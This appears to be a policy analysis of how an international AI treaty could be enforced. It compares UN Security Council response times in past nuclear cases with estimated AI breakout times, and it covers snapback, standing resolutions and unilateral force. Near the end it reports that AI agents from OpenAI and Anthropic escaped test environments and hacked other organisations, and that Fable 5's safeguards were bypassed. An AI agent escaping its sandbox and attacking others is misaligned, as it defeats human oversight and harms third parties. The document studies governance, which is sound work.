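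According to a note to that version, no international body like the IAEA exists for AI. This still seems true, and there is no sign that governments are negotiating one that could make referrals. The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments talk, and a scientific panel that gives them shared evidence. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He repeated the appeal to the Security Council a day later, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

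Governments disagree over even a much smaller step. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

Researchers have also thought much more about detection than about what should follow it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals but does not cover what happens after a violation is detected. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five existing security arrangements but leaves the response to confirmed violations for future work.

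### The Council's record against the AI routes

The table compares the Council's past response times with estimated AI breakout times. "In time" means the Council would have voted before the breakout was complete. The comparison assumes that the agency discovers the breach on the first day and refers it immediately.

| Route | Breakout time | Iraq 1991, resolution (28 days) | North Korea 1993, resolution (40 days) | Iran 2006, resolution (177 days) | Iran 2006, sanctions (322 days) | North Korea 2003, resolution (1,249 days) |
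|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | About an hour | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Existing data centre, 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Further training of a finished model | Perhaps 3 days | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Existing data centre, 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | In time by a day | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
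| New data centre, fastest case | 4 months | In time | In time | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| AI research | 9–18 months | In time | In time | In time | Only if it takes 11 months or more | Too late |
| New gigawatt data centre | 1–3.6 years | In time | In time | In time | In time | Only for the slowest sites |

The Security Council never adopted a resolution on Syria's reactor or on the attack on Khan Shaykhun. If it likewise adopted none after an AI violation, it would not act before the breakout was complete, whichever route the violator took.

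The table makes the Council look faster than it is, because a vote doesn't stop anything by itself. The resolution on North Korea that took 40 days imposed no penalty, and the one on Iraq that took 28 days came when sanctions were already in force. A fair comparison also has to include the steps before and after the vote.

### Two scenarios

If a state secretly switched all 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre to a 10^26 FLOP training run, the run would take 29 days and copying the weights would take another hour.

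Detection could be quick. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test for signs of training in a data centre's power use. The test catches most disguised runs within a day. About one in seven runs using the best disguise was still undetected after a day, but that disguise required 93 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. On the same chips, that would lengthen the run from 29 days to 56.

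The first scenario therefore allows one day for detection. The accused state uses all five days it has to explain itself, and the Executive Council orders an inspection a day later. The state takes its full 24 hours to open the site. Over the next two days, the inspectors confirm the breach and the Executive Council makes its finding. The nine days from detection to the finding are less than half the 20 that the IAEA Board took after inspectors photographed the convoy in Iraq. The referral goes out on the day of the finding, the Security Council orders sanctions 28 days later, and the sanctions take another 60 days to have an effect.

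In the second scenario, the state has no suitable data centre. It secretly collects 100,000 chips and builds a site for them in four months (120 days), matching the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre. It then carries out the same run, so breakout takes 149 days. Other states notice the site halfway through construction, on day 60. The later steps take as long as in the first scenario.

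| Step | Run in an existing data centre | Secret build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 day | 60 days |
| Explanation, inspection and finding | 9 days | 9 days |
| Referral | Same day | Same day |
| Council decision | 28 days | 28 days |
| Sanctions take effect | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Total** | **98 days** | **157 days** |
| **Breakout time** | **29 days** | **149 days** |

In the first scenario the response comes 69 days too late, and speeding up a single step is not enough. If the Council voted on the day of the referral, the response would still take 70 days in total. If the measure worked as soon as the Council voted, for example because someone at the site could cut the power, the response would take 38 days. A faster vote and an immediate measure together could make the response arrive in time. With an immediate measure, the Council would have 18 days to decide, and it took only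 five after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006.

The answer would also change if the training run took longer. With 29,000 chips or fewer, the state would need about 100 days, and the sanctions would take effect just before it finished. The same would be true if a dangerous model needed at least 3.4 times as much compute. Companies' largest runs now last seven or eight months. If the state had to train for that long, the Council could act in time if it moved as quickly as it did on Iraq, but not if it took 322 days.

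Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, though. A violator that expected an inspection could leave with the latest copy, so the time available to act may be shorter than 29 days.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They argue that if chips reported violations almost in real time, a cheater would have to gain a decisive advantage very quickly, perhaps within hours. But they assume that the other side responds immediately by leaving the agreement. If the response has to go through the Council, instant detection saves only one of the 98 days.

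The second scenario is much closer, with the response only eight days late. It would arrive in time if someone noticed the site by day 51. If the Council took 40 days, as it did with North Korea, someone would have to notice the site by day 39. If it took 322 days, as it did to sanction Iran, the response would be too late even if someone noticed the site on the first day.

How early other states could notice a breakout depends partly on whether they can detect the data centre. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 100 megawatts, and the cooling equipment for a site that size is hard to disguise. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones, but nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites with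 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips may have no traceable owner, so a state might obtain 100,000 without leaving an obvious gap in the records.

Under MIRI's draft, a building site also doesn't become a clear breach until the chips arrive, because the draft forbids undeclared clusters, whatever their purpose. Until then, the state could say it planned to declare the site in the next update to its chip register, due every 90 days. Iran could say much the same about Natanz in 2002.

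A state could avoid notice by building a smaller site, but the training run would then take longer. With 10,000 chips it would take 289 days. The steps after detection take 97 days, so other states would have more than six months to discover the run. Better training methods would leave them less time. If the compute needed for the same capability fell to a third in a year, as it has recently, the run would take 96 days, and the response would be too late even if other states knew about the run from the start.

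### The pessimistic case

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance. He writes that if such a system discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". The same is true of several routes in the table. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips could finish before a day-long test raised the alarm, and the accused state would then have more than a day to acknowledge the complaint.

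Daley also gives a reason to expect disputes about the evidence. To check that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. The same information reveals how quickly a country could expand its computing capacity and which sites do military work, so governments restrict access. This leaves doubt about whether the other side is complying, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more intrusive inspections. Better analysis may not help, because it also lets a rival learn more from the data it receives.

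The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 had the same problem, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. To settle doubtful cases, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

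An accused government could exploit such doubts. In the nuclear cases, the Board took between nine months and more than seven years to refer states that disputed the evidence or its meaning. The scenarios' nine days are therefore realistic only if the evidence leaves very little to dispute. Daley proposes remedies including checks throughout training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

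The second problem is that the United States and China, which lead in AI, are permanent members of the Council, so either could veto a resolution against itself. Syria, when it was accused, needed Russia to veto the sanctions. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The IAEA has never referred a permanent member, so its past referrals don't show how the Council would respond to one.

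If either of the two leading states breached the treaty, the case would probably not be referred under MIRI's draft, because the accused state could block the finding. A treaty council that decided by majority could make the finding and refer the case, but a veto would then stop it in the Security Council. Neither route would produce a binding decision, so the time available hardly matters for these breaches.

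The Council would have a better chance of acting in time against a breach by a third country. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is more than twice as long as the Council took to sanction Iran after the 2006 referral. The Council would also need the country to have no protector among its members, as Iraq had none in 1991.

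### Could visible preparations or a later response make up for the delay?

One argument that a referral could arrive in time is that a state has to assemble chips and power before it can train anything, and that others will see it doing so. The nuclear record gives this mixed support. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures. The older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but Baker writes that the weapons programmes behind those sites were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

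Iraq's plant at Tarmiya had a power supply of more than 100 megawatts, about what 100,000 H100 chips would need, yet the IAEA learned its purpose only after a war. Satellite coverage is much better today, and an AI agency would know what to look for. But the Council can be slow to act even when a site is discovered early. It imposed its first sanctions on Iran more than four years after Natanz became public. Watching for construction also doesn't help if the breakout uses a data centre that already exists and is permitted.

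A thief would also need chips to run a copied model, which is a real obstacle. A model with two trillion weights needs the memory of about 50 H100s, and under MIRI's draft, having that many chips outside a declared facility would itself be a violation. But compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would let the model fit on 16 chips, which the draft allows. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that even 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling, so other states would struggle to find them.

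A state that has just trained the model faces almost no such obstacle, because it can run the model on the same chips. Producing a token (a word or part of one) takes roughly two operations per weight. At the rate assumed for training, 100,000 chips could produce about 10 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies of the model each writing 10 tokens per second. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, the chips could run 100,000 copies. A ban on selling the state more chips might achieve as little as the ban on enrichment technology did in Iran.

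Some breakout windows last for months. In Gan's model of a pause between two rivals, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up. The model assumes that the leader responds to cheating by restarting its own programme at once, without needing approval. If the leader had to wait 97 days for a Council measure, as in the scenarios, the agreement would be worthwhile for only about the first seven months of the pause, down from 18.9. If the response took more than about 155 days, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start, because the delay would leave less than the required 6.9 months of the window. The Council took 177 days to adopt its first resolution on Iran, and that resolution contained no sanctions.

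The window also shrinks as the pause goes on, so a deadline that works at first can fail later. In Gan's example, a rule requires detection within a year. A follower that started cheating 12 months into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who exposed it after ten months would have met their deadline, but the breakout would already be complete.

The last reply is that punishment can deter even when it comes too late to prevent a breakout. Iklé's argument leaves room for this. Gan's model includes no punishment after a successful breakout, but its figures suggest how large one would have to be. In the main example, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement (before the cost of monitoring). A certain penalty of more than 0.7, just over a fifth of what the breakout is worth, would make cheating worse than complying,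 even if nobody could catch it in time. But if the country saw only a one in four chance of being punished, the penalty would have to exceed 2.8, almost as much as the breakout is worth. The payoffs are illustrative, but they show how much deterrence depends on whether governments believe the punishment will come.

Syria had little reason to believe the Council's threat of Chapter VII measures, and the chlorine attack on Sarmin came ten days after the Council had repeated it. Libya and Iran, which both appear to have stopped weapons work in late 2003, are better evidence for deterrence. But if they stopped because they feared punishment, they probably feared the United States, which had invaded Iraq that March, rather than the Council.

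A state that expects AI to give it a lasting advantage would be harder to deter than either of them, because it might reasonably believe that nobody would be able to punish it by the time they tried.

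## Could the Council's decision be prepared in advance?

Governments could act faster after a violation if they decided the consequences beforehand. Inspectors would then only have to establish a breach. There have been three notable attempts at this. In 1946 the United States proposed removing the veto over punishment for atomic violations. Sixty years later Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed a standing Council resolution that a noncompliance finding would activate. In 2015 the Council adopted the snapback rule for Iran, the only one of the three that has been used.

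### The Baruch Plan

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 left out enforcement because its drafters did not want to imply distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, added enforcement.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch's opening speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, listed offences that should carry fixed penalties, including possessing a bomb, separating material for one, and seizing a plant that belonged to the planned international authority. No permanent member could veto the punishment. Baruch said he wanted to change the veto only for this problem, and his reason was timing: "The bomb does not wait upon debate." A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant on its own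 territory might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

By December the Americans had turned this into a promise by the permanent members, written into the treaty, not to use their veto to protect a violator, according to the text that the Soviet delegate sent home in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). The authority would still report serious violations to the Security Council, and the Council would still have to vote, so the plan would have removed one obstacle to a decision without making the decision automatic. A permanent member that was ready to break the treaty could also have broken its promise about the veto. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* similarly argued that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse to accept the punishments Baruch proposed.

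The commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported Andrei Gromyko's objection at the meeting that the Council's work rested on the unanimity of the five great powers, and that dropping this rule for atomic sanctions contradicted the UN Charter. A cable from the Australian delegation, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), records his view that the veto proposals were "tantamount to a revision of the Charter". Baruch had said that only would-be violators wanted a veto, which Gromyko called "light-minded". But Gromyko accepted majority voting inside the inspection agency, so the veto dispute concerned punishment rather than inspection.

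The Soviet government also wanted a ban on atomic weapons before any control system. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Council that the American proposals were one-sided and would secure a monopoly for one country (*Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He had some reason to worry about majority votes, because most UN members were then closer to the United States and, without the veto, could have declared the Soviet Union a violator and punished it.

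The plan would probably have failed even without the veto clause. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Americans would not give up their own bombs until the controls were working. The plan's failure is therefore fairly weak evidence that great powers will never limit their veto, though it shows what they are likely to say if asked to.

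### A resolution that waits for a finding

Goldschmidt thought it was unrealistic to abolish the veto. Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, instead proposed that the Council adopt one binding resolution under Chapter VII that named no state. Whenever the IAEA found a state in noncompliance, three measures would apply automatically:

- Inspectors could go anywhere, see any data and question anyone until the agency was satisfied that the state had declared everything.
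- The state would have 60 days to conclude a different type of safeguards agreement, which would stay in force even if the state left the NPT.
- The state would have to suspend sensitive work such as enrichment for ten years, and the Council could extend the suspension.

Goldschmidt stressed that none of this would trigger sanctions or force. The measures were meant to limit the damage and give diplomacy more time. By 2009 he had softened the third measure so that the suspension would apply only if the state also failed to cooperate fully. He had also added a second resolution, which would treat a state's withdrawal from the NPT after a finding as a threat to international peace and require that state to surrender the material and equipment it had received under safeguards.

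In Iran's first case, the Council made the suspension of enrichment compulsory 310 days after the Board's finding of September 2005. Under Goldschmidt's rule, the obligation would have started on the day of the finding, more than four months before Iran began enriching again. But Iran ignored the Council's order when it came, and might have ignored an earlier one too.

The Council has never adopted such a resolution, although *Concrete Steps to Improve the Nonproliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2009) includes a draft. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Goldschmidt blamed some nuclear-weapon states for delaying or opposing enforcement.

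Christopher Ford, a former US official who attended the Board's meetings on Iran in 2003, gave a fuller explanation. Ford (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”*, first asked whether the Council could legally use Chapter VII against a violation that had not happened yet, and found no persuasive reason why it could not. (The Council's 2001 order to freeze terrorists' assets had already bound all states at once.)

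Ford's doubts were political. Under a standing resolution, the measures would go ahead unless the permanent members agreed to stop them, so the real decision would move to the IAEA Board in Vienna. Ford saw no reason for Russia and China to accept this when they were using their vetoes, or the threat of them, to protect Iran and North Korea. He thought the Council might accept a modest version limited to inspection powers and lasting safeguards, but he did not expect it to accept even that.

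### How snapback reversed the vote

Six years later, the permanent members did accept an automatic mechanism, though only for one country and for ten years. On 20 July 2015 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and prepared the lifting of UN sanctions (United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015)). Snapback was the safeguard in case Iran broke the deal. UN News (2025) and the text of a draft resolution published by the Jewish Virtual Library (2025) describe the procedure:

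1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. For ten days, any Council member can propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If nobody does, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

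The important change is in what the Council votes on.

| | Ordinary procedure | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| The Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Continuing the relief |
| One veto blocks | The sanctions | The relief |
| If the Council adopts nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because the only resolution that could help Iran was one they wanted to pass. Any of the three Western permanent members could veto it.

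France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025, 77 days after the IAEA Board's second noncompliance finding against Iran. Iran and the agency agreed on an inspection procedure in September, but it apparently did not satisfy the Europeans, because it set no deadlines for Iran and nobody could have verified its implementation before the 30 days ran out (Security Council Report (2025)).

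South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. It needed nine votes and received four, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the deal for six months, but the proposal failed by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The Western members did not need their vetoes in either vote because both resolutions fell short of nine votes.

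The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York. They included embargoes on arms and missile technology, a freeze on Iranian assets abroad, and bans on enrichment and nuclear trade, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that campaigns for pressure on Iran. Snapback took 30 days from the notice, without the Board referring the new case, whereas the Council took 322 days after the 2006 referral to impose its first sanctions on Iran.

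The comparison makes snapback look faster than it was, because the Council had already spent 2006 to 2010 negotiating the sanctions that snapback restored. The 30 days also exclude the wait before the notice. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States had left it, so the Europeans waited about six years to give notice. They did so 51 days before 18 October 2025, when the Council was due to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Until they gave notice, they probably thought that threatening snapback was more useful than using it.

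The right to send a notice can also be disputed. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, and most Council members replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia never accepted that the sanctions had returned. Before the vote on 19 September, its representative said snapback had no legal or procedural grounds and accused the three European countries of violating the deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. When Russia later argued that Resolution 2231 had expired, France replied that the old resolutions had returned three weeks before that and that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged this. France seems to have the better argument, since the procedure did not require the other members to agree that Iran had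 broken the deal.

The dispute had practical consequences in September 2026, when the United States asked the Council to renew the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions. The snapback rule had restored the sanctions automatically, but extending the panel's mandate for a year required an ordinary resolution. Eleven members voted in favour on 17 September, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026)).

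The American delegation accused Russia and China of suppressing reports that would implicate them. It said it would stop trying to set up the panel and focus on getting a chair appointed for the sanctions committee, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). This suggests the committee still had no chair almost a year after the sanctions returned.

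Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It can make a permanent member explain a veto but cannot override it. The Assembly discussed this veto on 1 October. China's representative blamed the American withdrawal from the deal and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

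Governments that want to enforce the sanctions still can. The European Union has reimposed its own economic restrictions, and NIAC, an American group that favours diplomacy with Iran, points out that Russia and China cannot stop the EU or the United States from adding more. But Iran can keep trading with countries that consider the UN sanctions void, and no UN panel exists to document what they sell to Iran.

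Almost 14 months after the sanctions returned, Iran was still rejecting unlimited inspections. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in the meantime, which makes it hard to judge whether the sanctions worked. Snapback showed that governments can make the legal decision quick and safe from a veto, but it did not make the opposing permanent members carry the decision out.

### What an AI agreement would gain

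The next table applies each design to the two AI scenarios from the previous section, in which a country other than the United States or China trains a forbidden model on 100,000 chips. Detection and the finding take as long as before, and sanctions still need 60 days to have an effect. Without a veto, the Council is assumed to decide in five days, as it did after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. The snapback clock starts on the day of the finding.

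| Design | Time for the Council step | Total, existing data centre (breakout 29 days) | Total, secret build-up (breakout 149 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision, at the speed of Iraq in 1991 | 28 days | 98 days | 157 days |
| No veto, as in the Baruch Plan | 5 days | 75 days | 134 days |
| Snapback with a 30-day clock | 30 days | 100 days | 159 days |
| Standing resolution | 0 days | 70 days | 129 days |

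No design would stop a training run in an existing data centre, because sanctions take longer to work than the run takes to finish, even if the Council decides immediately. In the secret build-up, a standing resolution or a vote without a veto would make the response fast enough. Snapback would not, because its 30-day clock is longer than the Council took with Iraq, and the clock would have to be shorter than 20 days. But without snapback the Council would often make no decision at all, so even a 30-day clock would be a large improvement.

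A snapback clock could also start before the finding, since the rule for Iran required only a notice from one party. If a government sent its notice on the day it spotted the secret site, the clock would run during the inspection. The total would fall from 159 to 150 days, which is still a day too late. This would also let a single government start the process on a suspicion.

The Council had old sanctions to restore against Iran, but governments would have to negotiate measures for AI from scratch, before anyone had broken the rules. One obvious measure is a ban on selling chips to the violator.

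A measure like Goldschmidt's might save more time than any sanction. A standing resolution could order the state to stop the suspected run and admit inspectors as soon as the agency made its finding. In the first scenario, the order would come on day 10, with 19 days of training left. But a government that had started the run in secret would have little reason to obey, unless somebody at the site could stop the computers.

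### False alarms and pressure on inspectors

If a penalty follows automatically from a finding, a mistaken finding leads to a mistaken penalty, and the danger grows with the severity of the penalty. Governments can be very confident in intelligence that turns out to be wrong, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. Ford discusses a timetable by Bennett Ramberg, another former US official, that would begin once a state had failed to correct a violation. The Council would demand compliance in week 1, all trade would stop in week 3, and military action would follow in week 9, so an error in the first week could lead to war two months later. The timetable would also be too slow for the existing data centre. Even if it started on the day of the finding, military action would begin around day 66, more than five weeks after the run had finished.

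The usual response to the risk of a false alarm is to make the automatic measures mild at first and easy to reverse. More intrusive inspections are a good first step because they are also the best way to find out whether the alarm was false. Pausing a lawful training run for ten days would set it back only ten days if the operators could restart from a saved copy, but deleting the weights would be much harder to reverse.

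Snapback was harder to reverse than it looked. The American ambassador told the Council that the return of sanctions "does not preclude later removal through diplomacy", according to Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*, but removing them takes an ordinary resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each veto. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting the automatic measures lapse after, say, 60 days unless the agency confirmed its finding. A violator's allies would then try to prevent the confirmation, but innocent states would not need every permanent member's consent for the measures to end.

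Automatic measures would also put more pressure on the people who make the finding. Goldschmidt proposes treating every special report on a state as a report of noncompliance. He says governments might fear that the agency's staff would then mention serious breaches only in their annual review, where they would attract less attention. He considers this unlikely, because staff who covered up a weapons programme would destroy the agency's credibility. The Board can also always soften its report to the Council, he adds, as it did with Libya.

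The record on Iran does not support his confidence. In 2003 the Director General and the Board both avoided calling Iran noncompliant, even though a finding of noncompliance would have led only to a report to the Council. Ford, who watched this happen, thought that giving the Board power over Chapter VII measures would make it still more political. If Ford is right, the Board would take longer to reach a finding, which would offset some of the time saved at the Council. In the secret build-up, a standing resolution leaves 20 days to spare, so a three-week delay in the finding would use up that margin.

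The treaty can reduce this pressure by making violations easy to recognise. The Baruch Plan would have done this by reserving dangerous plants for the international authority, and MIRI's draft does it by banning undeclared chip clusters. An automatic penalty suits such rules better than it suits disputes about how many operations a declared data centre has performed.

Ford raises another problem with measures that end once the state corrects its violation. When inspectors discovered a secret site in Iran, Iran usually let them in eventually but kept what it had learned there. Ford compares this to letting burglars buy whatever stolen goods the police find on them. The problem would be worse with AI, because a state could open its data centre, delete the forbidden model in front of the inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

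### Would the permanent members tie their own hands?

Goldschmidt (2011), in *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea*, argues that governments should agree on standard responses before the next crisis, behind a "veil of ignorance" about which states the rules will affect. This would make the talks less bitter and allow the Council to treat every violator alike, regardless of its allies.

Every government could guess which countries a standing resolution on AI would affect, because few countries have anything like 100,000 advanced chips. Russia and China likewise knew in 2009 that Iran would be among the first states to suffer from a standing resolution on nuclear weapons.

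Snapback is better evidence that permanent members can bind themselves, because Russia and China voted for it knowing it was aimed at Iran. In return, however, the deal lifted the existing sanctions on Iran and let the snapback rule expire after ten years. An AI agreement might offer a comparable trade, such as giving a country access to chips it could not otherwise buy and automatically ending that access if it broke the rules.

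That trade could work for a third country. To cover the United States and China, the agreement would need something closer to the Baruch Plan, under which permanent members would have given up the veto over their own punishment. Russia and China have never agreed to that. The snapback rule they accepted could restore sanctions only on Iran. MIRI's draft would not solve the problem either, because the United States and China could each block the finding required to trigger an automatic penalty.

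## Could an agreement act without the Council, or give itself more time?

An AI agreement can also meet its deadline by letting someone other than the Security Council act, or by making a breakout take longer. Governments have tried both with Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 without asking the Council, and the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal set limits so that Iran would need about a year to make the material for a bomb.

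### Force without the Council's permission

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" on its own if there is credible evidence that someone is developing, or is about to develop, artificial superintelligence in breach of the limits. The target does not have to be a member. The actions include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first, but it can skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

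The attacker must keep its action proportionate and state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions against a member that attacked without good reason.

Most treaties leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues make it explicit because they think the agreement depends on it, and they hope the short deadlines for disputes will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before attacking. In the earlier scenario of a forbidden run in an existing data centre, the ruling comes on day 10 of 29. An attack in the following two weeks could stop the run, but sanctions would come too late.

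The safeguards are weaker than they look. Any training run that takes a month is time-sensitive, so the exception for time-sensitive cases would cover most of the cases the article is meant for. The attacking government judges the evidence itself, and the review comes only after the attack has done its damage. The United States and China could also each block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

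The attacker could also be wrong, as in Iraq in 2003. A data centre training a forbidden model can look from outside much like one serving customers. Even a justified attack might not end the breach, since a copy of a model's weights is far easier to hide than Iran's enriched uranium.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack that has occurred. Lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. Members cannot settle this by agreeing to their own rule, because the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A country outside the agreement also has not promised to refrain from retaliating.

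Escalation would be most dangerous between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to treat an air strike on its data centres as a "measured" action that calls for no reprisal. Sabotage may be less risky. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and no war followed. But that operation took years to prepare, and an AI breakout could be over in weeks.

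### Orders that take effect within hours

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on export control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would require. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

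The government acted this quickly partly by not explaining its decision. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

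The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard way to assess such risks and no proportionate remedies. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the government had still not published its framework for AI models by mid-October. If the order was a mistake, the government was at least able to reverse it in under three weeks.

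The European Commission has moved much more slowly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against such companies. It judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions became public on 14 October.

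In early December, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened a case and was still assessing the replies. It might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But the hacks were over, so nothing needed to be stopped urgently, and the companies had a chance to answer before the Commission accused them of anything. The Commission also has to work out whether the Act, which exempts research, applies. Even if it does, a fine of up to 3 per cent of annual sales would punish a company without halting a training run.

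The American order worked within hours because Anthropic is subject to American law, ran the models on servers it could control, and obeyed even though it disagreed. A government that has decided to break a treaty controls its own courts and police, and can ignore a letter from a foreign ministry. The order also stopped people from using the models but let Anthropic keep the weights, and it is harder to make someone give up weights than to stop a model from being used.

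Such powers would be most useful when a company breaks the limit and its own government wants to stop it. This may be common, since companies own most of the largest data centres. If another state broke the limit, the United States could use the same kind of letter to stop its own companies' shipments of new chips there within a day, without a Council vote, but the chips already delivered would keep running.

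### How the Iran deal bought a year

If the response cannot be fast enough, an agreement can try to make the breakout slower. The 2015 deal with Iran did this with two numbers, which fit into a formula much like the one for an AI training run:

*breakout time = enrichment work still needed / (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)*

Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of work. In practice, Iran's basic centrifuges each did about 1 unit a year, half the earlier estimate. The deal limited how many of them Iran could run and removed most of its low-enriched uranium, which had already been through much of the work. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations.

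| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg |
| Work still needed for one bomb | About 1,500 units | About 4,150 units |
| Breakout time | About 2 months | About 10 months |

The US government estimated slightly longer breakout times, two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it, partly because Iran would have needed time to rearrange its centrifuges. Halving the number of centrifuges doubled the breakout time, and removing the uranium nearly tripled it. Iran also stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring.

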